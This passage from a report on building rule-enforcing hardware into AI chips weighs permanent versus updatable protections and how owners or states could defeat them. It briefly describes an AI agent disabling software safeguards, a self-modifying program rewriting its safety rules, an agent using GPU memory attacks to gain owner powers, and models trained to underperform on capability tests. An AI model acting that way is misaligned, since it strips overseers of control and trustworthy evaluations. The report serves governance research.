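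FlexHEG can enforce more complicated rules than Petrie's blocks, but an attacker who defeats one case and one processor frees the whole chip from them. Authorised parties can also update the rules, although researchers disagree about whether a protection should be changeable. Ansari finds no published figure for how much performance the chip would lose by passing all its data through the guarantee processor. For encryption alone, Petrie and Aarne estimate that protecting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power if the chip did the encryption itself.

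### Counters that chips already have

The cheapest design reuses counters already on the chip. The H100 has them for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption and traffic to other chips. Ansari describes a RAND proposal to add logic that compares their readings with limits set by a licence.

Ansari considers this the weakest of the three designs against an attacker. Nvidia built the counters to help programmers find faults, not to resist tampering, and they are accessible through the firmware. Comparing several counters would help, since someone who hid half of the operations would also have to explain the power those operations used. Ansari would use the existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and flexHEG for agreements between states. This seems sensible, because a company that falsifies a counter under its own country's regulator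 also risks a fine or prosecution, which a rival state does not.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Ansari reports that in RAND's version of offline licensing, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1% of its performance rather than stopping completely. A smuggler with 10,000 unlicensed chips would then have the computing power of 100 licensed ones.

RAND compared this scheme to Intel On Demand, a programme in which customers paid to unlock features already in their server processors. Intel has apparently abandoned the programme. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting code in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Critics had objected to paying for circuits already in the processors they bought. The programme showed that a manufacturer can sell chips with licence-controlled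 features, but its reception suggests buyers may resist a lock on the whole chip.

A newer proposal, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026), would let an authority slow a chip at any moment and by varying amounts. The controls would be in circuits that no program can reach, because an AI agent with broad access to the computer it runs on might disable any software safeguard.

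The controls take advantage of how language models use memory. A model first processes the whole prompt, reusing a lot of data held in the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. It then writes its answer one token at a time, repeatedly waiting for data to arrive.

Ma and colleagues simulated an A100 chip and restricted its cache in different ways. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the main calculations for processing the prompt by 80%, but those for writing the answer by only 3%. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed the prompt calculations by 3% and the answer calculations by 80%. A throttle that covers both phases therefore needs at least two controls. Each would require at most roughly 10,000 extra one-bit storage elements, a negligible addition. The slowest took full effect in about 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a second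 on an A100.

Cutting a chip's speed by 80% makes a task limited by that speed take five times as long. This gives people more time to intervene, but the model can still produce the same answers. Somebody also has to decide when to throttle the chip, and Ma and colleagues leave detecting misbehaviour to other research. They assume that nobody can alter the chip, so their proposal would work better against a rogue program than against an owner with a well-equipped laboratory.

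### What a chip can and cannot measure

A chip can count its operations and the data it moves, identify the chips it exchanges data with, and check whether a program or file has an approved signature. It can therefore enforce rules based on numbers or lists, such as a maximum number of operations or a list of permitted programs.

O'Gara and colleagues describe how chips could limit their links to one another. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and check the identities of other chips before exchanging data with them. A regulator could then cap how many others each chip may communicate with. Encrypting the links would make the cap harder to evade, because only approved chips would receive the keys to read the data. But such caps matter less as developers learn to train models over slow connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters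 across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. O'Gara and colleagues expect this kind of training to affect licences less, since every chip would still need one wherever it was.

A chip cannot measure the purpose of a computation, because each chip in a large cluster mostly multiplies tables of numbers, whatever the model is for.

Patterns in a cluster's activity give some information about the type of work. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals such as power consumption and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy. That accuracy is too low to justify shutting down chips automatically. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs, a classifier that was right 95% of the time about both training and other work would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. About five out of six alarms would be false. Operators could also disguise a training run by adding pointless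 calculations, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against this kind of evasion.

A guarantee processor can partly overcome this limitation by requiring software that judges content, such as classifiers. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved flexHEG devices can decrypt them, and only to run the model with its misuse safeguards in place. A customer could then run the model on its own premises but couldn't remove the classifiers. But the classifiers would still make mistakes, and the method can't protect models whose weights are already public.

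The guarantee processor could also halt a training run when the model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. The hardware can ensure that the test takes place, but the safeguard works only if the test is accurate. Petrie and colleagues warn that a developer might train the model to do badly on purpose, and they consider making tests robust against this a very difficult open problem.

### How soon could it be built?

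Ansari rates each of 20 mechanisms for governing AI computation as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Nine are deployable now in at least some form, including export controls, inspections and the use of cloud companies' billing records, but none of the nine puts a rule into a chip.

The mechanisms that Ansari considers most necessary for verifying treaties are much less mature. Metering inside the chip, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches all still need research and development. No prototype exists of a system that would block a large training run until several governments had signed their approval, so Ansari rates that idea as speculative. Treaties need these mechanisms because rival states are unlikely to trust each other's records or let foreign inspectors examine their models.

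Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and others that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop built-in mechanisms, and that the new chips would then take about 4 years to become widespread enough. If the companies started now, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne use a different calculation but reach a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow 1 to 4 years to add flexHEG to all the leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace older ones in the most advanced AI work. Faster engineering would shorten only the first period, because the second depends on how quickly companies replace their chips.

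Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready by 2027, in time for a large wave of data-centre construction. The version built into the chip will almost certainly miss that date. Petrie and Aarne also consider adding a guarantee processor to existing machines, for instance by replacing the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. This would be quicker, but the added parts would be easier to separate from the AI chip.

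Firmware licensing could be quicker still. In April 2024 Petrie roughly estimated that developers could produce a first version in three months and a more robust one in six. But only the manufacturer can sign new firmware, so the timetable depends on whether the manufacturer is willing or a law compels it to. Two years later, Gomes wrote that full governance built into the chip was still unavailable for most hardware.

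Engineers have built or tested some of the parts. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power consumption in detail. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) described tests, using commercially available products, of ways to make an AI chip destroy itself when someone tampers with it. *WADJET* (2026) presents experiments with authorising whole jobs on chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

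Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors in one rack, according to VentureBeat. The encryption is meant to protect customers' data, but flexHEG devices would need similar encrypted links to control which chips work together. Ansari considers the lack of protection across several chips the main obstacle to using trusted execution environments to verify large training runs, but relies on a 2025 account that predates Nvidia's system. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so the protection would have to extend across many racks.

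## Is a protection stronger if it can never be changed?

The designs for rule-enforcing chips differ on whether anyone should be able to change a protection after the chip leaves the factory. Petrie's off-switches hold the authority's public key permanently in their circuits, while flexHEG accepts new rules from authorised parties. If a protection is permanent, attackers can't replace it, but engineers can't repair it either. Whether permanence is worthwhile depends on which part is permanent: the circuit, the first code the chip runs, the keys or the rule.

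### Circuits, code, keys and rules

A permanent circuit protects against anyone who controls only the software. No update can remove it, whether from a hacker or from a manufacturer under government pressure. But if the designers made a mistake, only a new chip will correct it.

When the first code a device runs, the boot ROM, is permanent, the device always starts with the manufacturer's own checks. If attackers could rewrite this code, they could delete the checks, and nothing that loaded afterwards could be trusted. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues security weaknesses, therefore lists the lack of permanent boot code as a weakness in itself (entry reproduced in Radical Notion's *CWE-1326*).

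A public key stored permanently in a chip stops attackers from substituting their own and then signing whatever they like. But if someone steals the matching private key, the chip will keep accepting the thief's signatures.

A permanent rule protects chip owners from the people in charge. A later government couldn't tighten the rule on existing chips to punish its critics, or loosen it for its friends. But nobody could correct the rule if its drafters had misjudged the danger.

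Dalrymple's original plan for flexHEG allowed the rules to change but set permanent limits on what new rules could demand. For example, no future rule could make a chip report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could enforce such limits. Someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" in a formal language, then write a permanent layer of code that enforced the definitions correctly from the start. The people who set the rules might also decline to limit themselves.

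Another reason to want permanent limits is that an AI might rewrite any other kind. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a formal version of this worry: if a program can modify all of its own code, then for any part containing a safety rule, some workable series of modifications rewrites that part. A component that vets each modification cannot guarantee the rule, because the program can rewrite that component too. An unconditional rule needs a boundary outside the program, for instance in hardware or an institution, that the program cannot change.

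The proof shows that such a series of modifications exists, not that an AI is likely to follow it. It also doesn't require a permanent boundary, only one that the program cannot change. An engineer may still change it using a key that the program cannot obtain. The circuit breaker that Young uses as a model for hardware limits works this way. It trips whatever the software does, but an electrician can replace it.

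### Flaws that last as long as the device

MITRE also lists the opposite weakness, an unpatchable root of trust, as *TID-220* in its catalogue of threats to embedded devices, which are computers built into other equipment. The entry acknowledges that many security functions rely on a root of trust that nobody can alter. But if the root of trust has a flaw, the manufacturer cannot correct the code or replace compromised keys. The devices stay vulnerable after the flaw becomes public, and their owners may have to replace them.

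One of the entry's examples is the Siemens S7-1500, a line of controllers for industrial machinery. Siemens loaded every unit with the same cryptographic secrets. Researchers found that an attacker could use the security chip from one controller to produce altered firmware that a different controller would accept as genuine. If each unit had its own secrets, breaking one would have exposed only that unit.

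Designers can avoid this mistake and keep the protection permanent by giving each chip its own private key, as Nvidia does with the H100. But all chips of one model still share their circuit design and boot code, so a flaw in either affects every chip, and replacing them all would take years.

### What happened to game consoles

Game consoles are the best available test of whether permanent protections hold against a device's owner. The manufacturer wants the console to run only approved software, while many owners want to run pirated games or their own programs. Owners have the machine at home and can spend years trying to break its protections. In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), Microsoft's Tony Chen said hackers had enabled piracy on every console before the generation that began in 2013.

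The Nintendo Switch's software protection lasted 13 months after the console's release in March 2017. In April 2018 the researcher Katherine Temkin described a programming mistake in its boot ROM, according to The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018). Anyone holding a console could exploit the mistake through its USB recovery mode, skip the signature check and run any software. Once the method was public, other owners could use it without repeating Temkin's research. At least 14 million consoles had the flaw, and other products with the same Nvidia chip may also have had it, according to Gadgets 360's *Nintendo Switch Hacked and Nintendo May Not Be Able to Patch It*.

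Nintendo and Nvidia could repair only new Switch consoles. The chip has fuses that can store small corrections to the boot ROM, but before shipping, the factory blows another fuse that prevents any more corrections (HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks*).

Temkin defended this arrangement in Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds ‘unpatchable’ vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles*, arguing that if the boot ROM accepted corrections after sale, anyone with a powerful enough exploit could install their own. This is a good argument when the attacker is a stranger, who cannot permanently corrupt the first code the device runs. It is much weaker when the attacker is the owner, who can use the exploit again at every start, and an AI chip that enforces rules has to withstand its owner.

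Microsoft's Xbox One, launched in November 2013, lasted far longer. Its operating system and other main programs each had their own protections and changing keys, so an attacker who broke one version couldn't run or decrypt the next, according to Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026). Only the boot ROM could not be updated. Microsoft kept the ROM's executable code to about 19 kilobytes and added defences against electrical interference, including random delays that made an attack harder to time.

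In early 2026 the researcher Markus Gaasedelen defeated the Xbox One's protection with two precisely timed disturbances of the supply voltage. Each worked about 1% of the time, so both worked in about one attempt in 10,000, and finding reliable timings took millions of restarts (Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*). The attacker has to open the console and solder equipment to its circuit board, but then controls all its software and can decrypt its games and firmware (Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*). Microsoft cannot patch the attack, but so far it works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S and Xbox One X.

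The 12 years may somewhat overstate the design's strength. Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* reports a suggestion that Microsoft weakened the motive for an attack in 2016, when it began letting owners install their own programs through an official developer mode. Someone may also have broken the console earlier and kept quiet. Even so, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, called Gaasedelen's work "an impressive feat".

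At the end of 2025, an anonymous hacker reportedly published secret keys that Sony had built into the PlayStation 5's processor. Sony cannot change these keys in consoles it has already sold. Red Hot Cyber's *PS5 BootROM Key Leaked, Sony’s Security Compromised* (2026) reports that they are widely accepted as authentic. The consequences are limited for now, because hackers could use the keys to decrypt and study the program that starts the console but would still have to get past Sony's other protections to run their own software. Sony could put new keys in future chips or recall consoles to replace their circuit boards, though Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* considers a recall unlikely because of the cost.

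### How far data-centre chips resemble consoles

The Switch and the Xbox One both had permanent boot ROMs, but the Switch's lasted about a year and the Xbox One's more than 12, so permanence didn't determine how long they held. The care put into the design and the attackers' motivation probably mattered more. But once the ROMs were broken, neither company could repair the consoles it had sold, because the ROMs couldn't be changed.

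A protection that held for twelve years would be ample for an AI chip. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that a generation of chips stays useful for the most advanced work for only 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor comes out. The Xbox One was already a legacy product when its protection was broken, so TechSpot thought the practical threat to Microsoft might be limited. If an AI chip's protection lasted only as long as the Switch's, it would be broken while the chip was still among the best available.

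The Switch's flaw was in the code's logic, so one discovery worked on every unit, whereas the Xbox One attack has to be carried out on each console separately. That discourages hobbyists, but it might not discourage the owner of a data centre. If modifying a chip took a technician an hour, modifying 10,000 would take about five person-years, which would cost little compared with the chips themselves. Tom's Hardware also suggests that an add-on chip could automate the Xbox One attack, and someone could presumably build a similar device for an AI chip.

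In other ways, an AI chip should be easier to protect than a console. A regulator could inspect a data centre, where thousands of modified chips would be hard to hide, whereas nobody inspects homes for modified consoles. Console makers also face millions of potential attackers, while far fewer organisations own large clusters.

The attackers' secrecy is a greater concern. Console hackers usually publish their methods, because they want recognition or want others to use them, and the manufacturer learns what to fix in the next model. A state that broke an AI chip would have good reason to hide it, so the manufacturer might go on producing the flawed design for years.

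### Protections that go out of date

A permanent protection can also fail because conditions change, even if nobody finds a mistake in it. This is a particular danger for cryptography, because the signatures on most licences and updates are secure only while certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of these problems quickly and work out the private key from the public one. The computer's owner could then forge licences for every chip that relied on that kind of signature.

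Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures designed to resist quantum computers, partly because AI might speed up the development of those computers. Two signature methods are safer than one only if they don't share a weakness. The Xbox One's boot ROM checked both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, but a large quantum computer would break both. The version of Petrie's off-switch that compares stored secret bits doesn't depend on the mathematical problems behind those methods, so it wouldn't become insecure in this way.

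A permanent limit on computation would age even if its cryptography didn't. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a fixed limit *L* allows a model as capable as one that would originally have taken

*L* × *r*ᵗ

operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about 3. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

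Estimates of *r* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates about 60. It tracks the least training computation any model has used to reach a given score on a set of benchmarks, then averages the trends for different scores using subjective weights. After three years, a fixed limit would be 8 times too loose if *r* were 2, 216 times if it were 6 and 216,000 times if it were 60. Nobody could sensibly choose a permanent limit with that much uncertainty.

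How quickly a fixed limit on computation weakens also depends on its size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency has improved much less for small training runs. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the improvement over a decade may be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. A limit such as 10²⁶ would weaken faster, because the gains are largest for large runs. Progress has also been uneven. At the size of 2023's models, replacing an older kind of network with the Transformer, which today's language models use, accounts for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale.

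A chip could have a permanent schedule that lowered its limit every year, but its designers would have to predict these jumps. If they assumed a rate of threefold a year and the real rate was sixfold, the limit would be 8 times too loose after three years. The computation used to train the largest models has also grown about fivefold a year, so a falling limit would soon block most leading developers' work, whether or not that work was dangerous.

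*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines how states might use flexHEG in treaties, considers a "ratchet" that would let rules become looser but never stricter. This would reassure owners that nobody could impose stricter rules on them later. But a limit on computation has to become stricter as algorithms improve, and the ratchet would prevent that. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that even an adjustable limit would stop working if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

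### A small core that accepts signed changes

Designers usually compromise by making only a small core permanent. The core contains the first code to run and a public key, and it accepts any update with a valid signature. A small core is easier to check for mistakes, and engineers can repair everything else. But an attacker who obtains the private key can change everything else too. MITRE's *TID-214* warns that someone who extracts keys from a root of trust may be able to sign malicious firmware with them. According to Design & Reuse, hackers obtained the PlayStation 3's main signing keys and could then install any software they liked.

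FlexHEG would reduce this danger by dividing the power to sign. Each of *n* parties would hold a key, and the chip would accept an update only if at least *k* of them had signed it. Suppose there are five parties and each has an independent 5% chance of having its key stolen during the chip's life. With a single key, the chance of a forged update is 5%. Requiring three of the five signatures lowers it to about 0.12%. The real figure would be higher if the parties stored their keys in the same kind of device, because one flaw could then expose several keys.

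Requiring more signatures also makes repairs harder. Suppose each of five parties has an independent 10% chance of refusing to sign an urgent correction. If three signatures are enough, the correction fails about 0.9% of the time. If all five are required, forgery becomes almost impossible, but the correction fails 41% of the time, and the system starts to have the disadvantages of a permanent one. *International Security Applications* nevertheless expects powerful states to insist on a veto. It warns that a state that had secretly learned to break the chips could refuse to sign the repair and remain the only one free of the rules.

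An update also has to reach chips whose owners may prefer the flawed version. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that each operating licence specify the oldest acceptable software version. With three-month licences, an owner could put off a repair for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but give honest operators more work.

Petrie and Aarne also consider a permanent minimum, a slower mode that would stay available to the owner whatever the authorities decided. It would limit abuse of the signing keys. But if this mode had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

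Moving the weakness to the signing keys is still an improvement in most cases, because the keys can stay in a few guarded places, while the chips are in the attacker's building. If thieves steal fewer than *k* keys, the remaining parties can sign an update that removes the stolen ones from the list. They would have to act quickly, because thieves who reached *k* could remove the honest parties instead. Dividing the keys doesn't help if a government can force enough of the parties to sign, because coerced signatures pass the chip's check like any others.

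A permanent core remains a weakness even if the software above it can be replaced. The Xbox One had a small core of this kind, but Gaasedelen disturbed the processor's voltage and took control before the processor checked any signature, which made Microsoft's signing keys unnecessary.

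## Can a chip enforce a rule against its own owner?

Physical access to the Xbox One let Gaasedelen restart it millions of times. The owner of an AI chip has the same advantage. Unlike a remote hacker, an owner can buy spare chips to practise on, control the power supply and temperature, and keep trying for months with nobody watching.

Household electricity meters pose a similar problem. A meter has to give correct readings in the home of the person who pays the bill, so suppliers seal the case and send people to inspect it.

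### What chip makers promise

The secure computing products on the market were built for a different problem. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) distinguishes three parties: the cloud company that runs the chip, the manufacturer that secures it, and the customer whose data it processes. The customer wants protection from other customers on the same machine, remote intruders and the cloud company's staff. Usually all three parties want the protection to work. A cloud company that spied on its customers would lose them, and a customer who distrusts one company can choose another.

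When a regulator imposes a rule, the party that runs the chip becomes the likely attacker, and it may have a lot to gain from breaking the rule. The regulator can't choose a more trustworthy owner, because this owner is the one it needs to constrain. A security feature designed for cloud customers may therefore give a regulator too little protection against the chip's owner. Ansari cites a RAND report which found that the security features of Nvidia's H100 do not protect the chip's own operation against physical attack.

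### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues demonstrated this weakness on current servers. In *TEE.fail*, they describe how they used physical access and equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret attestation keys from Intel machines. The machines were fully up to date, and Intel's system rated them as trustworthy. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment would cost about $170,000.

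With a stolen key, the researchers could sign false reports about what a machine was running, and anyone who checked the signature would accept them. They also passed off an attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer as their own, so unprotected AI work appeared to be protected. This was possible because Nvidia's scheme relies on the protected environment of the server's main processor, according to SecurityWeek. On AMD's newest servers, the researchers extracted a signing key from a program running under protection, despite a feature AMD had added to block earlier attacks of this kind.

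An owner could therefore carry out a large, unapproved training run and send the regulator a correctly signed report describing a permitted one. The regulator would probably trust the signed report more than a written declaration, although the owner could have falsified either.

Both manufacturers replied that they do not claim their products protect against such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier statement on physical attacks unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that AMD does not plan to provide a fix. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

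The reply is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the cloud company guards its buildings. It is less reassuring for the many services, especially in cryptocurrency, that use these products so that nobody has to trust the operator. Schneier on Security argues that such products are supposed to protect against physical access. A regulator needs protection against an owner with physical access, which Intel and AMD say they do not offer.

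They also can't easily add it to existing servers. Intel has indicated that no update to the processor's built-in code can change how it encrypts memory. Intel's earlier version for personal computers had stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, so Intel adopted a weaker method to support up to a terabyte on servers. Chuang and colleagues say that combining that scale with the old guarantees needs further research.

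Some services have responded by accepting only processors that they can confirm are in a secure cloud data centre, or that appear on a list of processors in safe hands. This helps customers who trust the data centre, but it does little for a regulator worried about the data centre's owner, because the owner's processors would be the ones on the list.

### Memory errors in Nvidia chips

TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, but other attacks require only permission to run a program. One is Rowhammer, which changes protected memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended it to Nvidia's chips, reporting eight changed bits on the RTX A6000, a workstation card, and none on the A100 data-centre chip or a laptop version of the RTX 3080.

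In spring 2026, three teams used errors like these eight wrong bits to take control of the whole computer. Two of the attacks, on cards including the RTX 3060 and the A6000, worked only if a safeguard that limits the card's access to the main memory was off, according to *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The third, described in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), worked on the A6000 even with the safeguard on.

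Nvidia had recommended another defence, error correction, which repairs one changed bit in a small block of memory and detects two. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that produces far more errors and overcomes this defence too. On an A6000 with error correction on, the researchers took control of the computer after four days of preparation and an attack lasting less than two minutes.

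The GPUThor attack caused errors on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 workstation cards. It caused none on the A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090, laptop RTX 3080 or the newer Ada generation of workstation cards. The A30 and A100 have high-bandwidth memory, as do the chips used to train leading models, and none of these studies produced errors in it. But neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor tested the H100, and some of the unaffected cards may have defences that a better attack could overcome. Lin, Yan and colleagues report that Nvidia's security notice suggests several generations, including the H100's, may be vulnerable.

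These findings matter more for customers who rent time on a chip, or for an AI agent running on it, than for owners, who already control their computers. A customer or agent might be allowed to run only ordinary programs, and could use an attack like this to gain the owner's powers. An owner could benefit from the attack if a rule depended on usage records stored in the vulnerable memory. Counters built into the chip's circuits, as in Petrie's off-switches, would be much less exposed.

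Error correction is an optional protection that can slow a card by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud companies that left it off by default, even though they had no rule to evade. An owner trying to evade a rule would have another reason to turn it off, so a regulator would need a chip that doesn't let the owner do so.

### Security features that outsiders can't inspect

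A regulator who relied on Nvidia's existing features would also have to take much on trust. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues tried to work out how the H100's protected mode operates. Nvidia publishes only general descriptions, and most of the relevant code is either inside the chip or available only in a form that people can't easily read. So they intercepted messages between Nvidia's software and the chip and compared them with the company's patents.

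Gu and colleagues still couldn't settle some basic facts about the chip. A talk described one of its small internal processors as responsible for attestation, while the patents named another. The researchers consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are in the trusted part of the chip. But if specialists can't tell which component signs the reports, a foreign government will find it hard to establish that the component has no backdoor.

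Secrecy doesn't make a design weak, and it may slow attackers down. Petrie and Aarne observe that makers of secure hardware often rely on secrecy because physical protections are easier to defeat than good cryptography. Under a treaty, however, publishing the details of an enclosure helps rivals both to trust it and to plan an attack. The flexHEG proposal favours openness, so its physical protections would have to work even against an attacker who had read the plans.

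### From a workshop to a state laboratory

Ansari thinks that current techniques such as signed firmware can in principle deal with the flaws in a chip's code that companies would look for. TEE.fail suggests that some companies could also attack the hardware physically. A firm with thousands of AI chips can easily afford $1,000 of equipment and an engineer who can solder. Keeping the attack secret may be harder, because employees would have to carry it out and any of them might report it.

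Well-resourced criminal groups have less to fear from whistleblowers, and they could attack a chip by measuring its power use or disturbing its voltage. Ansari doubts that Petrie's small security blocks have room for defences against these attacks, because experience with bank cards suggests that such defences take up extra space. But even 10,000 blocks of twice the size would add only 1% to the transistors on an H100. The added design work may be a bigger obstacle than the space, since engineers would have to make a very small circuit resist attacks that have defeated larger ones.

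A state laboratory can open a chip and rewire it, but the time this takes limits how many chips it can modify. Suppose each chip takes one specialised machine a week. A state with 50 such machines would need 200 weeks, or almost four years, to modify 10,000 chips, and by then newer chips would have replaced them in the most advanced work. If practice cut the time to a day per chip, the same job would take less than seven months.

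Ansari's view that such attacks don't scale therefore depends on the cost of attacking each chip after the first, and nobody has published a good estimate of that cost. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best existing enclosures, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

The best enclosures also protect devices that are very different from AI chips. When Petrie and Aarne were writing, only four products, all specialised devices for handling secret keys, had the highest rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, although someone did break an older IBM model. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much hardware security research concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts.

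### When one breach is enough

If chips share a secret, an attacker may not have to open thousands of them. Chuang and colleagues could use the key from a single processor to sign false reports about any other. A regulator who checked only that each signature was genuine might accept reports for a whole data centre signed with one stolen key. If the regulator had a register of chips and required a report signed with each chip's own key, the attacker would have to steal a key from every chip. The register would not help if someone stole the manufacturer's key, which is used to certify all the others.

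Shared software can create the same weakness. Petrie and Aarne consider an enclosure whose exact electrical properties serve as a secret key, which the chip needs to decrypt its firmware. Cutting the enclosure changes these properties and destroys the key, so in principle the chip can no longer run. But one decrypted copy of the firmware could unlock all of a sophisticated attacker's chips, and a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could supply that copy.

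States might prefer to plant a backdoor in the chips during design or manufacture. This possibility worries Ansari more than laboratory attacks do. The owner would never have to open an enclosure, so even a perfect tamper sensor would detect nothing.

One defence is to publish the guarantee processor's design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips differ from the design, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

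1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If every chip has the backdoor, scanning one is enough, provided the inspectors recognise what they see. If only 1% have it, inspectors need to scan about 300 chips for a 95% chance of including one with the backdoor. Detailed examination can destroy the chips, so inspectors can't check them all. Scans also don't help if the mistake is in the published design, because every chip will match it.

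Petrie and Aarne also suggest putting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device and having them vote, so that the other two could outvote a compromised one. This works only if the manufacturers are independent of one another, because a backdoor in a component that all three bought from the same supplier could control the vote.

### Chips that disable themselves

Tamper response, such as erasing keys and blowing fuses in flexHEG, is meant to make a physical attack pointless. If the fuses ruined the chip, the attacker might still learn something from the attempt, but would have to buy another chip to try again.

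The response has to be faster than the attacker. Recreating a key from the enclosure's electrical properties might take seconds, while active sensors can react within milliseconds. But active sensors need a battery, and an attacker may try to disable them first. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest spreading out many sensors that can each trigger the response. Each chip could also send a regular signal that all is well, and the authorities would investigate if the signals stopped.

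Saboteurs could also set off the response to cripple a competitor's data centre. Petrie and colleagues would keep the trigger separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could activate it remotely. That should stop a hacker, but not an intruder who can physically tamper with the hardware. Some of the proposed sensors also respond to unusual temperatures or voltages, so interfering with a building's cooling or power might set off many of them at once. Designers can make the sensors less sensitive, but this makes it easier for a careful attacker to avoid detection.

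A sealed enclosure for a whole rack may be quicker to develop than one for each chip, but a single alarm could then destroy dozens of chips.

Governments may want to disable chips for their own reasons. Petrie and colleagues suggest that export rules could require tamper response as a precaution against a foreign state seizing the chips. The exporting country would see this as protection for its technology. The importing country might worry more about operating licences, because the exporter could shut down the importer's data centres in a dispute by refusing to renew the licences. Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable for one country to hold such power. Requiring several countries to agree before a shutdown would reduce the risk of abuse, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

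Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated their rules can be. Reaching a very high standard of physical protection could take several years. They expect the first systems to rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and security cameras, perhaps with a makeshift way to wipe the memory after a break-in. These measures could be useful in a country whose regulator can enter the building, but a hostile owner would control the locks and the cameras.

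### Evidence instead of unbreakable chips

State laboratories can probably defeat any enclosure, so Ansari asks only that an attack by a state leave evidence. This approach follows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries have diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. The IAEA can't prevent a government from opening a sealed container, but it can make the opening hard to hide.

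Tamper evidence has an advantage when the attacker needs many chips. Suppose a state can open and reseal an enclosure so skilfully that an inspector would notice only one time in a hundred. If it did this to 1,000 enclosures and the chances of detection were independent, inspectors who examined them all would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, chance of finding nothing. The real chance could be much higher, because a method that leaves no trace on one enclosure may leave none on the others. Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but they think it would be difficult to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

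Tamper-evident enclosures should also be available sooner. They probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to data-centre chips would take 2 to 10 person-years, and they suggest a project that would produce something usable within one to three years.

Whether evidence deters a state depends on how much the state could gain before anyone found it. Petrie and colleagues describe a simple model of an agreement between rivals. It suggests that the agreement would be stable if early detection kept a cheater's chance of winning the AI race to 75% or less, as long as the participants thought that an uncontrolled race had at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and did not value winning much more than the existing balance of power. Their threshold is about 1.5 times as much. The numbers fit a rough calculation in which keeping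 the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth nothing. Cheating is then worth

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

which is almost the same as keeping the agreement. A government that thought the race was safer, or wanted victory more, would have reason to cheat even if it expected discovery.

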